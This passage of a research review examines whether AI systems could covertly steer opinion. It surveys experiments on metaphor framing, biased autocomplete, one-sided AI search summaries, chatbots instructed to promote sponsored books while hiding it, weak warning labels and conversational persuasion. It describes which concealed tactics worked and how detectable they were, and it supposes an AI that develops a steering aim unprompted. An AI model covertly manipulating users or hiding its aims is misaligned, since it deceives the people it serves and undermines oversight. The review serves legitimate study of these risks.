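The strongest claims for the power of a single word come from research on metaphors, and other psychologists have contested them. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half of them read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half that it was a "virus infecting" it. When asked what Addison should do, the beast group was more inclined to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and the virus group was more inclined to suggest social reforms.

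In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the effect remained. Hardly anyone said the metaphor had influenced them. Most participants cited the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions.

The metaphor affected which aspect of the crime problem people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either word also had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how readers interpret what comes after it.

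Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, then gave people a list of policies to choose from. The metaphor still influenced their choices, and its effect was just as strong on people who could no longer remember it as on those who could. This would be nearly ideal for covert steering, because a single word could change which policy readers prefer even though they forget it within minutes.

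Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that the rest of the report was also influencing readers. It said that the city's "defense systems" had weakened and that the city had "succumbed", phrases that fit both a beast and a virus. The researchers wrote a version without these supporting metaphors, added a neutral condition in which crime was a "problem", and in two of their four experiments asked for people's preferences both before and after reading.

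They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four studies. The first three had about 250 participants each, and they calculated that each had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so these studies were too small to settle the matter. The fourth had 1,026 participants. They scored each participant's top two choices from 0 (two social reforms) to 2 (two enforcement measures). The average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

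In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied by reconsidering one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. In 2011, 35 raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but 242 new raters in 2014 gave it an average of 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform and looked only at people's first choices. The effect reappeared in this analysis. Readers of "beast" were 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment, and 5.1 points more likely in a new one.

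The reclassification helped Thibodeau and Boroditsky's case. Under the old scheme, the combined data went against them because "virus" readers appeared keener on enforcement. The disputed policy was also the only one of the five whose popularity differed significantly between the two groups. But they also ran an experiment without that policy, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of "beast" readers and 53.4 percent of "virus" readers (p = 0.039, not far below the customary limit of 0.05). A German team also reproduced the original effect in 2016, according to FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

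The metaphor probably has an effect of perhaps five to eight points under favourable conditions. The 2011 paper described the effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. But in the experiment with two choices, 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's effect.

Steen and colleagues did find a large change in both experiments that measured opinion before and after people read the report. People favoured enforcement more once they had read about crime, whichever metaphor the report contained. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Part of this may be a sensible response to the facts, because the first question was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about a place where crime was soaring. Still, a system might be able to influence people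 more by choosing what they read about than by choosing the words.

Even then, the AI might not get the result it wanted. Marginal Revolution's *Covering immigration is a mixed bag* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that followed French television viewers from 2013 to 2017. When channels covered immigration more, moderate viewers became more likely to take a position at one extreme or the other, mainly because the coverage revived prejudices they already had.

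### What weakens a frame

Most framing experiments show each participant one version and ask for an opinion straight away, but political argument is seldom so one-sided. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, in which some participants read frames from both sides. Competition changed the effects of framing but did not eliminate them, and strong opposing frames tended to offset each other. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. This is a problem for the strong form of the steering hypothesis, in which the system's main advantage is repeating its preferred wording in a billion conversations.

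In later experiments, Chong and Druckman let days or weeks pass between the messages. Most people gave the most weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message kept their opinion for longer. An AI trying to steer people covertly might therefore face a trade-off, because careful thought makes a change of mind last longer but also gives people a better chance of noticing the framing.

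Firm opinions also seem to make people harder to sway. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found in 2013 that the crime metaphors influenced Republicans less than Democrats or independents, and Republicans favoured enforcement more from the start. This evidence is thin, because each experiment included only 30 to 75 Republicans. Knowing more about the case also gives some protection. *Controlling the narrative* reports that euphemisms had less influence, but still some, when the act was described in more detail.

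People often ask chatbots about subjects on which these defences are weakest. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar zoning rule probably has no opinion on it, knows little about it and hears no opposing view before deciding. The same person has held views on abortion or immigration for years and hears the other side's vocabulary every week. An AI's framing would therefore probably have more influence on obscure or new questions than on those that divide whole populations.

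### Why "delve" is the wrong kind of word

The spread of marker words can't show whether word choice is changing what people think. A person who says "delve into the budget" instead of "examine the budget" hasn't changed the subject or their opinion of it.

Loaded words are the ones that matter, especially the names of policies, groups and actions. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), Republicans say "death tax" and "gun control", while Democrats say "estate tax" and "gun safety".

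Among words for groups, the best studied are the labels for people who live in the United States without permission. The appendix to the economist Milena Djourelova's *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023) compiles the results of six sets of survey experiments on immigration wording. It separates labels that describe the same people, such as "undocumented" and "illegal" immigrants, from wordings that also change what the reader learns. In three of the six comparisons between labels for the same people, the milder label reduced hostile views or support for restrictive policies by 8 to 11 percent. Two showed no effect, and in one the milder labels produced harsher views.

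All three comparisons of the second kind found an effect. Saying "immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants" reduced hostility by 29 percent, and saying "opportunity to become citizen" instead of "amnesty" reduced it by 18 percent. Leaving out "undocumented" before "Latino immigrants" made a difference of 6 percent. So swapping synonyms has a modest and unreliable influence, and wording tends to have more influence when it adds or removes information. An AI that wanted large effects would have to do more than swap synonyms, such as leave out facts, which outsiders can check more easily than subtle differences in tone.

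Words can also make a distinction easier or harder to express. American activists began using the term "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s. Women could already describe what their bosses did, but the term let them recognise one another's experiences as the same thing and demand a rule against it. An AI system could do the reverse by repeatedly calling both refugees and people looking for work "migrants". Fewer readers might then bother to ask which were which. They would still be able to make the distinction, whereas Newspeak was meant to make some thoughts impossible. But it is hard to tell how much the term "sexual harassment" itself changed people's thinking, because it spread with a political movement that was also campaigning, suing and persuading.

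### Whether years of exposure add up

These experiments may be too short to capture the effect of an assistant, which might use the same loaded word with the same person for ten years. An effect of half a point per week would become very large over that time if none of it faded. Suppose instead that each week's exposure shifts the average opinion by *s* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. The total then approaches *s* / (1 − *r*). If *s* is half a point and half of the shift survives each week, the total never exceeds one point. If nine tenths survive, the limit is five points. These figures are invented to illustrate that the rate of fading may matter more than the number of years.

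The best long-term evidence on a loaded term comes from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports many American newspapers and broadcasters use almost unchanged. In April 2013, AP banned "illegal immigrant" from its copy. The term virtually disappeared from its reports, mostly because they stopped mentioning legal status directly. The tone and amount of AP's immigration coverage stayed about the same. Local papers differed in how much they relied on AP, and an earlier version of Djourelova's study, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2020), found that articles using the term fell by 28 percent in outlets that relied on AP, relative to others.

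Djourelova used survey answers from about 190,000 people to compare opinion before and after the ban in counties whose newspapers relied on AP to different degrees. Support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more where reliance was one standard deviation higher. That is roughly 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, according to the American Economic Association's summary. The effect was strongest among moderates and in places with few immigrants, as one would expect if firm opinions and first-hand knowledge make people harder to sway. Djourelova found no effect on views about other political issues or on voting.

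Opinion on border security had hardly moved in 2013, the year of the ban, but there was a clear effect by 2014, and it was only slightly larger in 2017. So a change of wording can influence opinion for years, at least while the new wording remains in use, but these data give little sign that the influence keeps growing with continued exposure. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes also became less hostile in places with many Facebook connections to the counties most affected by the ban, so the local figures may miss part of the total effect.

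The estimated size of the effect calls for some caution. Djourelova estimates that support for border security fell by about 0.45 points for each percentage point by which the ban reduced the share of newspaper articles about immigrants that used the term. Daily papers had used it in about 30 percent of such articles, so if the same relationship held throughout, removing the term completely would reduce support by more than 13 points, from a base of 55 percent. That is a larger proportional fall than in any of the experiments that showed participants one label in place of another. One possible reason is that AP copy also reached people through radio and television, which the newspaper figures leave out. When Djourelova simply related newspapers' use of the term to local opinion, with the same controls, she found practically no relationship. The direction of the effect is fairly credible,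 but its estimated size is not a safe basis for predicting what an AI could do.

An assistant might expose people to its choice of words more than a newspaper does, since it talks with the same person daily and on many subjects. But AP's case is not a close model for covert steering, because the agency banned a term publicly, almost eliminated it, and dropped information about legal status along with it.

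A chosen word can also lose its effect over time. The psychologist Steven Pinker coined the term "euphemism treadmill" for the way polite words take on the associations of the words they replace. "Moron" and "imbecile", for example, were once clinical terms and are now insults. If an AI called every eviction a "relocation", people would still see their neighbours' furniture on the pavement, and after a few years "relocation" might sound as bad as "eviction".

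## Influence through autocomplete, summaries and recommendations

People in the experiments on wording read words that somebody else had chosen, but with autocomplete they send such words under their own names. An email program predicts how a sentence will end and shows the prediction in grey, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. Other tools choose what people read. A search engine puts an AI-written paragraph above its links, and a shopping assistant picks a handful of books out of thousands. People use these tools to save time and haven't asked for an opinion, so they have little reason to be on guard. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text.

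A system that steered people through autocomplete, summaries or recommendations could skip the second condition in the chain, because they wouldn't have to adopt its vocabulary. It would only have to make some views easier to express or find than others.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this "latent persuasion". They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

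When a writer argued strongly against the view the assistant was assigned to promote, its suggestions supported the writer's view instead, much as ChatGPT repeats its users' nouns. The researchers therefore had their software insert a reminder of the assigned view just before the writer's latest sentence. With the reminder, 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the assigned view.

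People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. They still wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual standards of psychology.

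Few people noticed the bias. Of those whose own view the assistant supported, 10 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those it contradicted. This grouping is rough because the researchers didn't ask people about their original views until after the task.

Largely the same team ran two follow-up experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They had 2,582 participants in total and registered their plans before collecting data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the details. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with a GPT-3.5 assistant whose suggestions favoured it and were about 24 words long. Afterwards, the people who had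 used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a scale from one to five, equivalent to about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered four other subjects: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see whose views had changed. People who used the biased assistant had shifted in the direction of its bias, while the control group had not. About three quarters of those with AI help nevertheless called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

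An average shift of half a point could mean that almost everyone moved a little, or that one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other. The information scientist Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing the result of an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. But a change in survey answers about testing in schools doesn't show that people would vote differently. When the Associated Press stopped writing "illegal immigrant", opinion on border security shifted without a change in voting.

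The suggestions also contained arguments, not just loaded words. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The participant could see the whole argument. These experiments are good evidence for the weak form of the steering hypothesis, in which wording and argument work together, but they do not show that word choice alone would have changed anyone's opinion.

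### Why writing a view may change it

The assistant may have influenced people simply by telling them things they had not thought of. To check this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group in the first experiment the assistant's arguments as a list to read before writing. This group's opinions moved less, so writing with the assistant seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because the list was shown once while the suggestions kept appearing. Jakesch and colleagues had found a similar hint in that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the arguments had gradually convinced people, the posts should have leaned further that way as they went on.

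Psychologists have several theories of how writing could change an opinion. People may feel uncomfortable when what they have written doesn't match what they believe (cognitive dissonance), and adjust the belief to fit. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm view work out what they think from what they do, so someone who has just written a paragraph in favour of testing concludes that they support it. Another possibility is "biased scanning", in which the arguments for one side are fresher in the writer's memory when the survey comes. That effect would probably fade soon, whereas a revised belief might last. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find out which theory is right.

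In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. None of these theories easily explains this result. People who refuse every suggestion are not a random sample, so this finding is less secure than the main one. If it is correct, the suggestions must have influenced people even without being accepted.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a plausible account of how this could happen. They interviewed 19 people who had just written a post with a biased assistant, and played back a reconstruction of each session so the writers could explain what they had been thinking. The suggestions appeared a second or two after a writer paused, often before the writer had finished forming a thought, and they were hard to ignore because they were at the cursor. "Well, now I'm not thinking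 about what I'm writing," one participant recalled. "I'm reading the sentence."

Judging a suggestion took less effort than inventing a sentence, and many participants kept anything they did not disagree with. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could delete anything they wanted. Some resisted. One noticed how positive the suggestions were and resolved not to use them, and another tried to type too fast for any to appear.

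So a writer can reject the assistant's sentence and still take up its subject. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people wrote more about the topics the assistant had raised, even after allowing for the suggestions they had accepted. Some of this overlap must come from the writers, because autocomplete continues what they have begun, so a person who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The interviews suggest that at least part of the overlap comes from the assistant.

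An AI that covertly steers people may find it more useful to change the subject they write about than the words they use. A person can write five sentences about how social media harms teenagers without considering a false statement or using a word they would object to, but they have spent that time on only one side of the question.

### Summaries that come first

A summary has to leave things out, so whoever writes it can influence readers without lying. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, using a mock search page on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Four of the page's twelve results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most of the 2,004 participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which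 GPT-4o had written from the same results with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

The summary contained only information already on the page, but it still moved people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or 8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Summaries about harms and summaries about benefits both had this effect, but only those about harms significantly changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

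People who knew little about the topic were more affected by the summaries of benefits, but familiarity with it did little to reduce the effect of the summaries of harms. People who generally trusted AI to be accurate were also easier to influence, though not on every measure. These results broadly fit the evidence on framing. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect because participants could not click on any results to read more.

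A smaller experiment indicates how much it would help to read more than the summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and wrote a version of each with the opposite verdict. For example, they changed "Customers praise the camera's picture quality" to a sentence about customers' concerns. The 278 participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading a summary and a set of real reviews, in one order or the other.

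A summary shifted the rating by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if people saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 if they saw it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the two disagreed, people gave more weight to the reviews, so reading them could undo the effect of a misleading summary. But many people will stop at the summary. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see one are less likely to follow the links below it.

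Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. People who say they pay little attention to AI summaries may therefore be mistaken.

### The price of hiding a sales pitch

Recommendations can influence people without persuasive wording. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. They had heard that the AI was trained for the task, so they had some reason to defer to it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) found that an AI's recommendations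 could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes, with or without a written explanation.

The most informative experiment on recommendations is about shopping. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software had randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five models from different companies, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

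| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

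Placement alone had little effect, and a chatbot that wasn't told to persuade was not significantly better at selling sponsored books than a search page. The large effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so this ability to persuade seems to be common among models of that generation.

The right-hand column measures how many of the books a participant named as promoted were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The figures are low mainly because most people noticed nothing. With the openly promotional chatbot, 22.3 percent of participants sensed some bias, and about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

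The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and explained why each would suit the reader. They rarely invented anything. Conversations were most likely to end with a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. This is only a correlation, since each model chose its tactics during the conversation. But it is consistent with the survey experiments on immigration, in which wording tended to matter more when it added or removed information. A reader can discount praise for one book more easily than a lack of enthusiasm for the others.

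Instructing the models to hide their aim reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. Compared with the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, the extra sales fell from 34 percentage points to 14, and the extra correct identifications fell from 14 points to 6. Both fell by about 60 percent, so the models became harder to notice roughly in proportion to the influence they lost.

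In the transcripts, the models hid their aim mostly by using all their sales tactics less. When promoting openly, they tailored their pitch to the reader 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Under concealment, this gap shrank to 33 points, and they almost stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. These differences in tactics and language account statistically for over 90 percent of the lost sales.

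If a more capable system faced the same trade-off, it would lose influence as it became harder to detect, which would count against the strong form of the hypothesis. However, two data points are too few to show how influence changes with detectability, and the researchers collected them in separate rounds a few weeks apart. The models were also following a written instruction to hide their sales pitch and had not been trained to do so. A system trained through interactions with millions of customers might find tactics that sell well without attracting attention. Even the weaker version had a considerable effect. Participants chose sponsored options twice as often as they would have by chance, and fewer than one in six sensed any bias.

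Promotion is also easier to hide from customers than from an investigator. Even when the models were concealing it, they wrote an average of 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. No single customer would notice the difference, but anyone with the transcripts and the list of sponsored books could find it in an afternoon.

After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then told them about the sponsored books and let them choose again. Among people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one keeper in seven gave it up. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. Keeping the book may also have been sensible,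 because the sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of readers' favourites, and learning of the promotion gave participants no particular reason to think their book was bad.

### Why most warnings fail

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether making people aware of the influence would reduce it. They told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others straight afterwards. Neither changed how far opinions shifted, a result Naaman summed up as "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

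The warning and the labels in the book experiment did not help much either. They reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance, although the margin of error includes reductions of up to about 12 points. Even though the labels were on the screen, only about a third of the books that these participants named as promoted were sponsored, again counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Perhaps they read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without connecting it to what the chatbot said.

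Research on sycophantic AI, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, has produced similar results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed labels changed what people thought of the system, but not how far they followed its advice. The paper suggests that a label appeals to people's considered judgement, while the influence may come from feeling understood. Noticing a bias without a label may not protect people either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who recognised a chatbot's political bias were hardly less influenced by it.

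One recent experiment did find a warning that reduced a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

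The plain label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98 percent of each group realised this, with or without the label. This raises doubts about a rule in the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. A label may still be useful where people can't tell that AI is involved, such as in a feed of short posts.

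It is less clear why disclosing the instructions worked when Williams-Ceci's warnings about bias did not. The disclosure was more specific, and it revealed an intention to deceive, which people tend to resent. Someone arguing with a chatbot can also answer back, and the participants who saw the instructions reported more counterarguing. Someone writing an essay is focused on the essay. The researchers tested the position, the method and the concealment together, so nobody yet knows which part mattered.

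Even this warning removed only half of the effect. The warning also depends on an operator who knows the system's purpose and is willing to publish it. A company that was secretly steering its users would leave the warning out, and if the AI had developed that aim by itself, the company might not know about it.

### From one session to everyday use

Most of these experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where they complete surveys for small payments, so participants had a reason to hurry. In the 2023 study, the assistant affected people who finished their post in under 160 seconds almost twice as much as those who took four to six minutes, though it still had a clear effect on the slower writers. People would presumably take more care over a letter to their employer, but most of what they write with autocomplete is not that important to them.

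The choices had low stakes too. In the book experiment, about two thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. In the social media study, the researchers deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. These findings don't show that a chatbot could persuade someone to take out the wrong mortgage or support a different political party.

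The assistants were also far more one-sided than a system could be without risking detection. Most suggestions in the 2023 experiment supported the same conclusion, and the search summaries left out one side completely. A real system with a slight bias might suggest the favoured view 55 percent of the time instead of 50. Nobody has measured whether the effect shrinks in proportion to the bias or disappears when the bias is that small.

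A slant can also push people away from the view it favours. Wise and colleagues had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, opinions moved in the intended direction. But more than half of the liberals who talked with the chatbot for higher spending moved away from its position, as did a third of the conservatives who talked with the one for lower spending. These proportions are uncertain because the study was exploratory and its results leave out 178 of the 514 people recruited. If the proportions are roughly right, a system that gave everyone the same slant would turn some people against its view, and one that adjusted its slant to each user would need to know a good deal about them.

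The largest gap in the evidence is how the effect changes over time. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions shortly after a single session. Dolan notes that the shift might disappear within weeks or grow with repeated use. Someone who uses a biased assistant every day may come to rely on it more, or may eventually notice that it always brings up the same points.

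## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and whether there is a ceiling

A chatbot can argue openly instead of hiding its influence in a summary or a half-finished sentence. It can answer objections as they come up and produce figures for as long as the other person keeps reading. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured how much this changes their opinions. This makes the fourth condition in the chain, that the influence is strong enough to change what people believe or decide, one of the best tested. The experiments also suggest why chatbots are persuasive, and vocabulary seems to have little to do with it.

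### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement such as "Britain should build more prisons" on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group, which has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the persuasion group's average rating is then 61 and the control group's is 52, the conversation shifted opinion by an average of 9 points. The control group is necessary because people often give a slightly different answer the second time, even without a chatbot.

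As in the autocomplete experiments, a shift of 9 points does not mean that 9 percent of people changed sides or would vote differently. Because opinions can revert within days, the better studies contact participants again weeks or months later. Some people never reply, so researchers must check that those who do are similar across groups.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, is the largest project of this kind. About 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

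Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for the first stage of training came with a gain of 1.6 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

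The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through post-training. The method that worked used a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the openly available Llama models. It raised a small one from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

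The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions about strategy. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by getting the other person to talk at length. Personalisation added about 0.4 points, even when the model knew the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion.

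Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in the conversations to find out what the successful ones had in common. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

More claims also meant more false ones. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate by the researchers' standard. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since telling a Llama model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts about bus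 fares runs out of reliable ones.

Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations in which the AI's combination of size, training and instructions was expected to be most persuasive. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in them were inaccurate.

### Chatbots and voters

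Opinions about the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election moved much less. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, also from December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was largest among people who had opposed that candidate, and larger when the chatbot talked about policies than about personality.

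Lin and colleagues found larger effects elsewhere. Before the Canadian and Polish elections, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by around 10 points. Shifts also reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. American voters had heard about Trump for nine years but had probably given little thought to psilocybin, so the gap between the two American results fits the evidence that framing works best on unfamiliar questions. But the Canadian and Polish results show that effects can also be large in national elections.

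Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success. The chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay factual. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this put them on their guard, which makes the result more impressive, but it also means the experiment did not test covert influence.

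### AI against expert persuaders

These studies compare chatbots with no persuasion at all. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares them with human persuaders, pooling seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found practically no difference between AI and people. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations, when even 0.2 would count as small. But the individual results varied a great deal, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gave the AI no chance to respond to the reader, and most of those messages came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

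More recent models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text and were not told whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

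The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders to compete against the AI. One group came from a tournament in which 1,154 survey workers had competed to change people's minds. Another consisted of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international championship, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI, with prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

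| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the questions a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
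| AI at human speed and message length | | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | | About 13 to 14 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group.

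In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They applied the lesson about facts, making 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

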